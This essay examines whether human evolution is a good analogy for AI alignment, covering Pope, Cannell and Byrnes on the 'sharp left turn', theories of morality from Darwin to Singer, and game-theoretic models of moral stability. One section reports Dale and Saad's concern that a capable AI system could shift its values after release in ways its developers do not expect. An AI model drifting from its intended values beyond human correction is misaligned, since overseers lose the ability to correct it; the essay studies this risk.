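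The commenter replied that the argument had only ever depended on the weak claim. That is true if the argument is only a warning that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. But predicting catastrophe requires an estimate of how far behaviour will move, which the weak claim does not provide.

### What selection shaped and what training shapes

Pope thinks we can learn very little about AI from human evolution, even if people's values have diverged far from fitness. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping a learning process and the brain circuits that produce reward. Each person then forms values by learning from experience. If we knew how someone learns, what she finds rewarding and what has happened to her, knowing about evolution would not help us predict her values any better.

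Most AI training changes the trained system directly. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts all of a network's parameters in whatever direction improves its score. Pope compares this to learning within one human life.

| | Natural selection | A person's learning | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which influence how a brain learns | Connections in the brain | The model's parameters |
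| How often | Once a generation | Constantly | At every training step |
| What counts as success | Leaving more descendants | Whatever inherited circuits reward | A score that developers choose |
| Could the learner understand that standard? | No ancestor had the concept of fitness | Partly | Often, since models learn from human writing |

The last row matters most for the human case. Selection can only act on differences between individuals. No early human had the idea of inclusive fitness, so none could value it more than others did, and selection could not favour people who cared about it. On this account, people who learn about fitness today and carry on as before have not lost an aim as they became more capable, because their ancestors never had it.

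Pope also disputes the usual comparison between ancestral and modern people, which treats humans as a system that trained in one environment and then moved to another. A woman born in 1990 learned her values in a world that already had contraception, so any difference between her and her ancestors combines the effects of new options and a different upbringing. People who were already adults when a new option arrived would be better evidence about the effect of the option alone.

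Pope does not claim that learning produces exactly what reward favours. Most people would not press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family. This is a failure by the standard of reward, but it also means that their learned attachments persist when a powerful new option appears. Similarly, Pope expects that someone who loves dogs would not wipe them out if she gained great power over the future.

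Pope originally gave evidence from human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in judging how values arise from training, and evidence from evolution about 4 per cent. He has since shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI systems. These are surely better evidence about AI than human learning or evolution, but they cannot show whether people have moved away from fitness. On that question Pope agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky. He describes a "near-total misalignment" between human values and inclusive fitness, which he thinks was predictable given how evolution works.

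Unlike parents, developers can also choose what to reward, as *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out. A child's brain may reward cheating or cruelty whatever the parents want. The same essay warns that even successful breeding might not be enough, because dogs bred to be superhumanly intelligent might still love their owners but replace them with better ones.

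### Counting humans

Cannell disagrees with Pope about the human record. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species at producing copies of their genes. He also argues that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find ruins left by earlier species that built civilisations and then died out, but nobody has found any.

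Critics replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone has 30 per cent fewer once the whole population carries it. The gene will still spread. If each parent originally left one surviving offspring, each will eventually leave 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and the population will shrink by 23 per cent every generation. Cannell answered that by the critics' measure, a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would be a perfect success as long as all ten carried it.

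The critics are right about what selection favours within a species, but Cannell's figure is still relevant because it shows that growing knowledge has not so far stopped humans from reproducing on a vast scale. The absence of ruins is much weaker evidence. Humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, so we have only one case, and Cannell notes that we would not be here to discuss it if our species had failed too early.

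His figure also says nothing about how many descendants people could have had, so it is compatible with the growing shortfall that Soares describes.

### A designer who comes back

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, tries to preserve the comparison between evolution and AI training in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, so he replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants each to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a brain that learns, an aversion to pain and a taste for sweet food when they are hungry. She tests her design in Africa, finds that it works and leaves. Unlike evolution, Ev has a goal, and she chooses the rewards herself, as an AI developer would.

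When Ev returns in 2025, the drives she installed are all still there, as Sotala would point out. She also finds ice cream, video games and astrology. Byrnes thinks she would be astonished, because humans had changed their own conditions. Each invention gave people options that Ev had never tested, and some of these options led to further inventions.

Some people use drugs to alter their inherited drives. They take Ozempic because they dislike how hungry they get, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. Sotala could say that they are using one inherited desire, perhaps for health or status, to overrule another. Even so, a drive that people can turn down with a drug limits their behaviour less than one they can't change.

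Byrnes doesn't say whether Ev would be pleased. She might be delighted if she wanted a great many humans, but not if she wanted everyone to have as many descendants as possible. So the story supports the claim that new capabilities make behaviour hard to predict, but not the claim that the outcome is bad by the designer's standard. Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, while AI developers can watch and correct their systems. Byrnes considers this difference important, though he doubts that people can keep up with an AI that continually makes discoveries.

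### What each side has to concede

Soares and Yudkowsky cannot treat contraception as a clean break with the past, because people controlled the size of their families long before it existed and many still want children. Their thought experiment about a treatment that replaces children's DNA may also fail. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) replies that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. Filling cells with spare copies of DNA would take few resources, but organisms do not do it, because extra copies do not produce more individuals with the same traits. Parents who accepted the treatment would lose no fitness in this sense if the replacement for DNA passed their traits on to later generations.

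*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also suggests that a stronger desire for children might have left fewer humans alive today, because people would have had less time for the work that led to industry and larger populations. This is possible, but as a commenter pointed out, it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. The essay still accepts that a selection process can produce creatures whose goals differ from what it selected for, which is close to Sotala's weak claim.

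Sotala's side has to concede that a drive can persist while the behaviour it produces changes completely. How much a drive limits behaviour depends on how specific it is. Few kinds of thing satisfy hunger, and it stops when people have eaten enough. Concern about suffering has no such stopping point, and people can act on it by feeding a child, eradicating a disease or deciding to have no children. Persistent inherited drives are therefore a better reason to expect stable eating habits than stable moral behaviour.

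## The view that morality is a by-product of intelligence and follows reason

If inherited drives leave so much of moral behaviour undetermined, something else must determine how people act on them. Charles Darwin, Francisco Ayala and the philosopher Peter Singer all attribute much of this to intelligence. Singer makes the strongest claim, that reasoning leads people towards one particular moral principle.

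### Darwin on the moral sense

Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as well developed as a human's. First, the social instincts lead members of a group to enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for one another and help one another. Memory then produces remorse. Hunger is strong but brief, and its strength is hard to recall after eating, while attachment to companions persists. A man who stole a companion's food therefore compares a faint memory of hunger with a concern he still feels, and regrets the theft. Once the group has language, its members can tell him what they expect, and habit makes it easier for him to comply.

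In Darwin's account, intellect leads a social animal to judge its own conduct by a concern for others that it already had. Darwin also thought natural selection had strengthened sympathy, because the communities with the most sympathetic members would rear the most offspring. On this view, selection favoured sympathy directly, and conscience was a by-product of adding intellect to it.

A conscience could still approve of almost anything. Darwin wrote that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this because many human societies had limited their populations by killing infant girls.

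Darwin nevertheless expected reasoning to widen people's sympathies. He thought that as tribes joined to form nations, anyone could see by the simplest reasoning that they ought to extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only an "artificial barrier" would keep that sympathy from reaching people of every nation.

### Ayala's three abilities

Ayala (2010), in *The Difference of Being Human*, argues that the moral sense as a whole is a by-product of intelligence. He separates the capacity to judge actions right or wrong from the code by which a person judges them. Biology gives people the capacity for language but does not determine whether they speak Spanish or Chinese, and he thinks morality works the same way.

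The capacity requires three abilities:

1. People must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions. Pulling a trigger is open to moral judgement only if the person knows that the bullet may kill somebody.
2. They must be able to make value judgements, such as that an enemy's death would be better or worse than his survival.
3. They must be able to choose between actions. Nobody is to blame for digesting food, because nobody can decide not to.

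Ayala holds that advanced intelligence brings the abilities to anticipate the consequences of one's actions, make value judgements and choose between courses of action, and that people with all three will make moral judgements. He argues that selection favoured intelligence because it helped human ancestors make tools, which they could do once walking upright had freed their hands. Someone shaping a knife has to imagine using it later and understand it as a means to cut. Better toolmakers survived and reproduced more often, so foresight and abstract thought increased over several million years. Eventually people could foresee how their actions would affect one another, and began to judge those actions. Ayala compares this change to water, which heats gradually but boils at a particular temperature.

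Ayala rejects direct selection mainly because fitness depends on what people do, and merely judging an act doesn't change how many descendants anyone has. This argument is unconvincing if judgements influence conduct, and Ayala accepts that they probably lead people to cooperate more and commit fewer crimes. He also accepts that the moral sense could eventually become an adaptation as a result. His thesis is therefore about how moral judgement began, and selection may have maintained it since.

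A bigger problem is that a swindler can have all three abilities. He foresees what will happen to his victims, prefers their money to their welfare, and chooses to cheat them. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking account of one's effect on others "in a sympathetic way", but none of the three abilities provides the sympathy. He attributes human empathy to advanced intelligence, which helps people understand what others feel, yet he accepts that other animals seem to have early forms of empathy. Darwin's version is more plausible here because it starts with sympathy and adds intellect.

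Ayala's account also fits values about care much better than values about purity. He excludes from morality any act that has no consequences for other people, and gives eating pork as an example. But Darwin thought that a Hindu who had eaten unclean food would probably feel more remorse than one who had stolen. The ability to foresee harm to others does little to explain that remorse.

Ayala argues that moral codes come from culture. They spread between people who are not related, and they can change within a generation. For example, many Western societies have come to see smoking as immoral and divorce as a personal choice. A code cannot last if most of it conflicts with human biology. Some norms, such as looking after one's children, raise fitness, but others have little to do with fitness or reduce it.

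He takes the variety of moral codes as evidence against the rival theory that genes and cultures shaped the moral sense together, because he thinks that process would have produced a more uniform morality. His own comparison with language weakens this argument. Selection could have favoured a capacity to learn the norms of the surrounding group, just as it could have favoured a capacity to learn its language, and the norms would still vary between groups.

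### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot tell where they will get off. His main example is counting. Baboons reportedly stay away from a thicket if four hunters enter and three leave, but lose track of larger numbers. Counting probably helped human ancestors survive too. But people who can count will eventually learn to divide, then discover fractions, square roots and irrational numbers. Selection favoured counting, and the later steps followed from the logic of numbers.

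Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Early humans helped their relatives and those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they could also ask one another for reasons. Suppose a woman takes nuts that somebody else has gathered, but objects when others take hers. If they ask why the cases differ, "because it benefits me" will not persuade them. She has to give a reason that does not depend on who she is. She might say that she deserves more nuts because she is the best warrior, but then she must accept that a better warrior would deserve more than she does.

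If "it benefits me" cannot justify a person's act to her neighbours, it is hard to see why "it benefits my society" should justify an act to people outside that society. Singer concludes that consistent reasoners will be drawn towards giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected, including any animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

Singer gives an example from inheritance law. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died owning it, until the revolutionary National Assembly ended this in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code soon limited inheritance rights to foreigners whose own countries granted the same rights to the French, but France removed that limit in 1819. This shows that concern, or at least legal protection, spread. It is weaker evidence that reasoning was the cause, because growing trade would also have given the French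 a reason to treat foreigners well. Singer accepts that larger communities helped, and reasoning is only one way that concern spreads.

Better evidence is that versions of the rule that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated appear in Jewish and Christian teaching, in Confucius and in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. Singer argues that this would be surprising if ethics were only an evolved tendency to help relatives and allies. However, all these traditions arose in large societies whose members had to deal with strangers, so a shared practical problem could also explain the similarity.

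### Why divergence from fitness could be an improvement

Someone who follows Singer's principle will regularly break Hamilton's rule. Suppose she can give up one expected child so that someone else has four more. Her inclusive fitness rises by one if the other person is her sibling, but falls by one if the person is a stranger. An impartial reasoner would see the same case for helping either one, because relatedness does not affect how much the recipient gains.

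The losses can grow with capability in two ways. First, better reasoning may convince her that strangers matter as much as cousins. This is drift in endorsement, and studies of cognitive ability and moral values can test whether better reasoning usually has this effect. Second, her society's knowledge lets her help more strangers.

Singer would not regard a person's lower fitness as a fault. He argues that a theory of where ethics came from does not establish what people ought to do, and that nobody has a duty to help their genes survive. A change that leaves a person with one fewer descendant and gives a stranger four more is a loss by the standard of her own fitness, but an improvement by the standard of everyone's welfare. Soares and Yudkowsky describe people's departure from fitness as a warning about AI, but Singer, writing about contraception in 1981, took it as evidence that "reason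 can master our genes".

Singer recognised that people who use contraception are still satisfying an inherited desire, so blood donation is a better case. More than a million people a year gave blood in Britain without pay, to patients they would never meet, and fewer than 2 per cent of donors in one survey cited self-interested reasons. But 94 per cent of people did not donate, and many of them must have reasoned at least as well as the donors. Giving a pint of blood also reduces a healthy donor's reproductive fitness very little, so donation shows that people can care about strangers but not that they will give up much for them.

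### Would selection remove impartial concern?

If concern for strangers lowers fitness, selection should gradually remove it. Singer answers that the ability to see why strangers matter is essentially the same as the ability to reason. People who lost it would also reason badly, which would make them worse at finding food and avoiding danger.

Suppose good reasoners leave 20 per cent more offspring than poor ones, but their concern for strangers reduces this advantage to 17 per cent. They will still replace the poor reasoners. Now suppose a variant appears whose carriers reason equally well but lack this concern. They have 1.20 offspring for every 1.17 that the other good reasoners have. If children always resemble their parents, the variant will grow from 1 per cent of good reasoners to half of them in about 180 generations, or roughly 4,500 years.

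Singer concedes that selection would break the link between reason and morality if it could do so easily, and his own examples suggest that it could. He says that some criminals reason brilliantly, and that people can understand the case for impartiality and still put themselves first. Selection acts on what people do, so it could break the link just by making them care less about the argument, even if they still understood it.

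He replies that people dislike inconsistency, much as they dislike hunger, and are uncomfortable defending one set of principles in public while living by another. This may explain why some people act on impartial arguments. But the link between accepting an argument and acting on it could still break, because people could also inherit a weaker dislike of inconsistency.

### Joyce's rival account

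The philosopher Richard Joyce argued in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that the moral sense is an adaptation. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) summarises his view as the claim that people have an innate capacity for moral judgement, which evolved because it fostered cooperation. Ayala expects moral judgement to appear wherever intelligence is high enough, but on Joyce's account it would also require a history in which such judgements were advantageous.

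Experiments with babies count against Ayala's version. Singer describes work at Yale by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, in which babies watched one puppet return a ball and another run away with it. Babies as young as five months preferred the puppet that returned it, though babies that young are hardly capable of the abstract thought that Ayala's version requires. At eight months, they preferred a puppet that punished an unhelpful one to a puppet that rewarded it. Bloom, however, describes these preferences as the emotional basis of morality and not as morality proper.

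They also do not prove Joyce right, because even very early preferences can depend on experience. By three months, for example, babies prefer faces of the race they see most often. Evidence from monkeys is even weaker. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchins refused a reward when a neighbour received a better one for the same task, which looked like a sense of fairness. But Ayala cites later work by Silberberg and colleagues, who found that capuchins refused whenever they could see a better reward, whether or not another monkey got it.

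The two accounts may each be right about a different part of morality. A readiness to favour helpers could be an adaptation, while the conclusion that distant strangers matter equally could be a by-product of reasoning. Joyce's account would then give us reason to expect selection to maintain the readiness but not the conclusion.

Neither account specifies what people will value. Darwin's intelligent bees would have a conscience, but their duties would closely match what had helped hives survive. High intelligence and a moral sense are therefore not enough to produce values that diverge from what promotes fitness. Singer's argument also needs the claim that reasoning favours impartial concern over other moral codes.

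In the afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer gave up his original argument for that claim. A person can accept that her interests are one set among many without accepting that they are no more important than other people's, because the first is a description and the second is a value judgement. Even if she accepts both, she might hold that pushing a stranger to his death is always wrong, including when it would save her own life. Her rule is as consistent as Singer's and does not favour her. Reasoning can rule out special treatment for oneself, but consistency alone does not show which impartial code to adopt.

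### Evolutionary debunking

Dale and Saad explain debunking with an example inspired by Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill, as a cause of people's values that had nothing to do with whether those values were correct.

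The best-known version is by Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*. Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks about them. Realists have to explain how these truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped people's values. If they are unrelated, it would take extraordinary luck for the values to be right. If they are related, realists might say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not their survival was truly valuable.

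Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, in which case evolution's influence on those attitudes is much less of a threat. Skarsaune (2011), a realist, replies in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

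Another reply is that reasoning can correct evolved attitudes. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for impartial benevolence. Selection explains why people put themselves first, but it is harder to see how it could have favoured equal concern for everyone.

Singer also draws on experiments about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person. Most would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although this too would save five lives at the cost of one. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. The minority who approved of pushing the stranger showed more activity in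 areas associated with reasoning. Singer suggests that the aversion to pushing evolved when people could kill only at close range, while the judgement that five deaths are worse than one comes from reason. Other researchers have questioned the validity of these results, and brain scans cannot show which judgement is correct.

Reasoning has to start somewhere, which is a difficulty for this reply. Singer appeals to principles that people might grasp by reason, as they grasp the axioms of mathematics. But selection could favour accurate counting because a baboon that miscounted the hunters could die, and it had no similar way to favour accurate beliefs about how much a stranger's suffering mattered. Singer can answer that people discovered irrational numbers even though nobody died from being wrong about them. The comparison works only if there are moral truths to discover, which Street disputes.

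Ayala's thesis would weaken Street's argument in one respect. If selection favoured intelligence and culture produced the moral codes, evolution shaped the content of people's values less than Street supposes. But Ayala thinks the codes that spread are mostly those that make societies successful, and a code can do that without being true.

### Choosing values for AI systems

A person who accepts a debunking argument may change her values, which would be drift in endorsement. Dale and Saad point out that an AI system could do the same, and that the arguments are also relevant to which values developers should initially choose.

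The most sweeping arguments would leave developers with no values they could trust. Telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because choosing that instruction also requires a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider these arguments the least plausible. Narrower arguments may justify correcting some values. For example, François Jaquet argues that people's bias in favour of their own species comes from tribal instincts. If he is right, an AI that simply adopts human preferences will adopt a bias that people should give up. People may also want their values to change in response to good evidence. If so, an AI that follows their preferences has to consider such arguments.

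Developers probably cannot keep debunking arguments from a capable system, because the premises are scattered through its training data and it could infer the rest. If it first encounters these arguments after release, its values may shift when its developers no longer expect it. But if developers train it to accept some of them, it might reject bias against other species as tribal, and then reject special concern for friends and family on the same grounds. It could also apply the same reasoning to its own values, since fallible humans chose them.

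Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, and that people be able to correct them later. Responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good response will not make an already dangerous AI safe. They want a powerful system to be slow to follow reasoning that leads somewhere unexpected, which is almost the opposite of Singer's attitude to the escalator, since he welcomes such reasoning.

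They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, developers train three copies of the language model GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The developers then show the copies invented evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, and ask them to vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

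Dale and Saad present this as a conjecture that needs to be tested by experiment. The design depends on its members making different mistakes, but three copies of one model might all accept the same bad argument because they were trained on the same text. The design also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, which is not true when driving on a motorway.

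## The view that selection keeps moral dispositions close to what pays

Singer conceded that selection would separate good reasoning from concern for strangers if it could do so easily. The fourth view holds that it often can, so moral dispositions last only where they benefit the people who have them. This doesn't make everyone selfish, because honest people attract partners more easily, and honesty can therefore benefit them over a lifetime even if each single lie would have benefited them too. The view predicts a morality that treats good partners well and doesn't let cheats profit from it.

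In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) built a mathematical model to find which moral principles would survive selection, and compared the results with the five original moral foundations.

### Payoffs and principles

In the model, members of a large population meet at random in pairs. Each of the two either cooperates or defects, and their choices together determine how much fitness each of them gains. Π stands for the table of these payoffs:

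| Your fitness if you | and the other cooperates | and the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | a | b |
| defect | c | d |

By convention a is larger than d, so "cooperate" is the action that is better for both players if both take it. Avataneo and colleagues call it the Kantian action, after Immanuel Kant.

Players maximise Π + m(Π) rather than the payoffs Π alone. Here m is a moral principle, a rule that adds a reward to one entry in each column of the payoff table. The reward is x in the column where the other player cooperates and y where the other defects. Selection acts only on Π, so a moral principle can affect fitness only by changing what players do or how others treat them.

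Care rewards whichever response gives the other player higher fitness. Sanctity, or purity, rewards the Kantian action whatever the other player does. Suppose two hunters do best if both go to a rich valley, but do badly if they hunt apart. If one has already gone to a poor valley, care would lead the other to join him there, while sanctity would lead the other to hunt alone in the rich valley.

Avataneo and colleagues define sanctity in an unusual way. They reason that disgust evolved because people who were careless with waste and hygiene spread disease to others, so purity originally meant protecting the community at some personal sacrifice. They acknowledge that some ethnographers regard purity rules as accidents of culture with no such benefit. Their definition also leaves out chastity, which largely determines people's purity scores on the MFQ-2.

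The other three foundations are defined similarly. Fairness rewards the response with the most equal payoffs. Loyalty rewards helping a player who cooperates and harming one who defects. Authority rewards getting as far ahead of the other player as possible. Avataneo and colleagues admit that their version of authority leaves out deference to people of higher rank and that their version of loyalty has no in-group.

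### What counts as stable

Their definition of stability comes from earlier work by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, and has two conditions. First, everyone in the population must have the same average fitness, because otherwise the more successful types would spread. Second, if a few mutants with any other preferences arrive, they must not do better on average than the existing members in any equilibrium where the existing members still treat one another as before. In an equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to the other's, judged by that player's own preferences. A moral principle is stable in a game if the preferences it produces there can be part of such a population.

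For example, suppose two families camp beside the same stream. Each can bury its waste, which takes work, or dump it in the water.

| Your family's fitness if you | and the others bury | and the others dump |
|---|---|---|
| bury | 3 | 0 |
| dump | 4 | 1 |

A family that cared only about fitness would dump whatever the other family did, because dumping gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other dumps. Two such families would get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off.

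Care and sanctity have the same effect in this game, since burying is both better for the other family and the Kantian action. Suppose they add a reward of 1 for burying when the others bury, and of 0.5 for burying when the others dump:

| What your family maximises if you | and the others bury | and the others dump |
|---|---|---|
| bury | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| dump | 4 | 1 |

When two families with these preferences meet, they are willing to bury their waste, and each gets a fitness of 3. If they meet a family they know will dump, they dump too, because dumping then gives them 1 and burying gives them 0.5. A mutant that always dumps therefore gets only 1 from nearly everyone it meets. A mutant that always buries gets at most 3, so no mutant does better than the families already there.

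The reward for burying when the others bury has to be exactly right. In the table below, the reward for burying when the others dump stays at 0.5.

| Reward when the others bury | What families with this principle do | A mutant that does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dump, and get 1 each | One that dumps with them but buries with its own kind, where it gets 3 |
| 1 | Bury with one another, and get 3 each | None |
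| 2 | Bury if the others bury more than a third of the time | One that dumps 60 per cent of the time, and gets 3.6 |

With a reward of 2, the families want to cooperate so much that they tolerate a partner who usually cheats. In general, x must equal c − a, the gain from cheating a cooperator, and y must be less than d − b. If y were larger than that, the families would bury even when their partners always dumped.

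The definition permits mutants that do equally well, which leaves room for random change. Suppose families that bury unconditionally become common by chance, and the original families cooperate with them. A dumper gets 4 from each unconditional family and 1 from each original one. Once more than two thirds of families are unconditional, the dumper's average rises above 3 and dumping spreads. So a morality can satisfy this definition and still be vulnerable to a gradual increase in overly trusting people.

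### Which principles are stable

Apart from borderline cases, the five foundations on Haidt's list are enough to produce every stable pattern of behaviour in every two-by-two game. This doesn't show that evolution needed five foundations, because there are very few patterns to produce. In almost all games where anything is stable, stable preferences favour cooperating either whatever the other player does or only when the other player is likely to cooperate. Fairness and sanctity can together produce both patterns, and so can care and loyalty. Only borderline cases require authority.

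Leaving aside borderline cases, at least two of the principles are stable in every game that has any stable preferences. People with different moral principles can therefore coexist without either group dying out. Fairness and loyalty are stable in all of these games, but care is not, because in some games a caring player gives way to an aggressor, who profits.

Avataneo and colleagues also examine what they call moral overdrive, in which the moral reward is so large that fitness no longer affects a person's choices. Overdrive can be stable. In one of their games, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the cooperator loses 1. Care with rewards of 1 and 4 makes a person cooperate whatever the other player does, and the rewards could be a thousand times larger without harm, because exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating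 with one.

But overdrive is never stable in a game where morality improves on what fitness-maximisers could achieve. In those games players gain by cheating a cooperator, so people who cooperate no matter how much they lose by it are easy to exploit. Singer's impartial reasoner has the same weakness if she gives to others however they behave.

The theorem is a little less damning than it sounds, because it compares moral players with the best equilibrium available to fitness-maximisers. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 0, fitness-maximisers could cooperate, but they could also get stuck in the equilibrium where both defect, which can't happen to people with an overriding moral motive. The comparison leaves out this advantage, though it would matter a great deal to anyone living in the worse equilibrium.

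### Morality and markets

Avataneo and colleagues tested the model on differences between countries. They contrast a prisoner's dilemma, such as two ranchers dealing with stray cattle, with trade in a large market. In the market game, people already do best by trading, so sanctity can be of any strength without making them worse off. Care has no application because no single buyer or seller can affect anyone else's fitness. They predict that more market-oriented societies will have more sanctity and less care.

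The measure of market orientation was the average of four World Economic Forum scores: goods market efficiency, labour market efficiency, financial market development and market size. The data on values came from the World Values Survey, which had no questions on moral foundations, so the study used stand-ins. For care, it used a question about whether it is important to help people living nearby. For sanctity, it used an index of postmaterialism, which is higher for people who rank democracy and free speech above low prices and law and order. As predicted, market-oriented countries scored higher on the sanctity measure and lower on the care measure.

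This is weak support for the model. Someone can value free speech over low prices and have no feelings about contamination. Countries with efficient markets also tend to be rich, and people who are not short of money may worry less about prices whatever games they play. Atari and colleagues measured purity directly and found it was higher in nations culturally further from the United States, which suggests the opposite pattern if anything. The care question also covers only neighbours, and someone in a market society might do less for them and more for people far away.

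The model also supports the prediction only weakly. It shows that strong sanctity would do no harm in a market, which isn't a reason to expect people to have it.

### New games

Making individuals more intelligent changes nothing in this model, because its players already choose the action that best satisfies their own preferences. A society's knowledge can still matter, because it can change the payoffs or create new games.

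Suppose a family by the stream finds a profitable use for the time it saves by dumping, so that dumping while the others bury now brings 5 instead of 4. A moral reward of 1 no longer offsets the gain from dumping. Families that used to cooperate start dumping, and their fitness falls from 3 to 1. Selection would then favour a variant with a reward of 2, because families with that variant can cooperate with one another again. The disposition has drifted in a direction that may be surprising, because a greater temptation to cheat produces a stronger conscience.

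This effect depends on the payoff from dumping. If that payoff rises above 6, a dumper and a burier together gain more than two buriers do. According to Avataneo, Norman and Persico's *Online Appendix*, no preferences are stable in such a game, so selection has no stable preferences to keep values close to.

New knowledge can also eliminate care while fairness survives. Suppose the families begin to make something that produces toxic waste, and each now gets −1 instead of 1 if both dump it. A family that meets a dumper now gets more by burying (0) than by dumping (−1). A caring family will therefore bury, and the dumper gets 4, which is more than the 3 that caring families get from one another, so dumping spreads. Fairness holds up better in this game because it rewards equal outcomes, including equally bad ones. If the reward for matching a dumper is more than 1, a fair family will dump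 in return, accepting harm to itself to stop the dumper from taking advantage of it. The dumper then gets −1 instead of 4, and fairness survives.

Giving to people on another continent is a different kind of new game, because the recipient cannot see what sort of person the donor is or treat her better than her neighbour who gave nothing. The model gives no reason to expect such care to last unless people at home notice the gift and think better of the donor.

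The definition of stability doesn't specify how fast selection would respond. Avataneo and colleagues suggest that moral principles could spread through genes, through individuals learning which principles work for them, or through people imitating successful neighbours. Genetic selection would take many generations to change the strength of a conscience, and Yudkowsky argued that contraception arrived too fast for genes to adapt. Imitation can work within a few years. But people often copy neighbours who are rich or admired rather than those with the most surviving grandchildren, so imitation could keep values close to what brings money or status while they move away from what increases fitness.

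### Hidden motives

All of these results assume that players can see one another's preferences. If they can't, the families by the stream are at a disadvantage, because a dumper who passes for one of them gets 4 at every meeting.

Avataneo and colleagues think that people can usually judge each other's moral character. In an experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers were better at predicting whether the other would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma after talking for half an hour, or even ten minutes. In other studies, people could predict a player's choice from a photograph taken at the moment of decision, and could pick out altruistic strangers from videos of them telling the story of Little Red Riding Hood. People's views of their own moral character also agree fairly well with those of their friends and relatives, who would have been most of the people anyone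 met in a small ancestral community.

Cooperation can break down when players usually, but not always, see each other's preferences. The families with a reward of 1 are indifferent between burying and dumping when they are certain that the others will bury. If there is any chance that the others will dump, they prefer to dump. Avataneo and colleagues therefore find that when each player has even a small independent chance of failing to see the other's preferences, no preferences are stable in the prisoner's dilemma. If either both players see each other's preferences or neither does, cooperation can survive in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the game with toxic waste.

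They correctly stress that most of their theorems still hold. But the theory holds up best where moral motives make the least difference, because the games that lose their stable preferences are those in which morality made people better off than fitness-maximisers.

Cooperation can also survive when preferences are entirely hidden. Avataneo and colleagues report that moral motives can then be stable if people with similar motives tend to meet one another, as relatives in a small band would. Larger and more mobile societies probably weaken that tendency.

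Capability matters if intelligence helps people hide what they are like. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model preferences and intelligence evolving together. Extra intelligence by itself lowers fitness, but a more intelligent player has some chance of deceiving a less intelligent one about her own preferences and what she will do. When deception fails, or when the two are equally intelligent, they see each other's preferences accurately.

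Heller and Mohlin show that, borderline games aside, a population can be stable only if everyone's behaviour is efficient, meaning that it gives the two players the largest possible total fitness. They also find, for games in which players can punish a cheat, that efficient behaviour is stable if and only if

gain from cheating < cost of extra intelligence / chance of deceiving a naive player

with the right-hand side calculated for whichever level of intelligence makes it smallest. The gain from cheating in the original stream game is 1 (4 − 3). If the extra intelligence costs 0.6 and deceives a naive family half the time, the right-hand side is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the right-hand side falls to 0.75. A deceiver then gains 0.8 on average for a cost of 0.6, and cooperation breaks down. Since inefficient behaviour is not stable either, the population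 need not settle anywhere.

This result bears more directly on individual intelligence than the other formal results so far. Moral dispositions become less secure when intelligence requires fewer resources or deception improves, even if the game stays the same. But the effect depends on the gap in intelligence between people. If everybody became more intelligent together, they would detect one another's deception as well as before.

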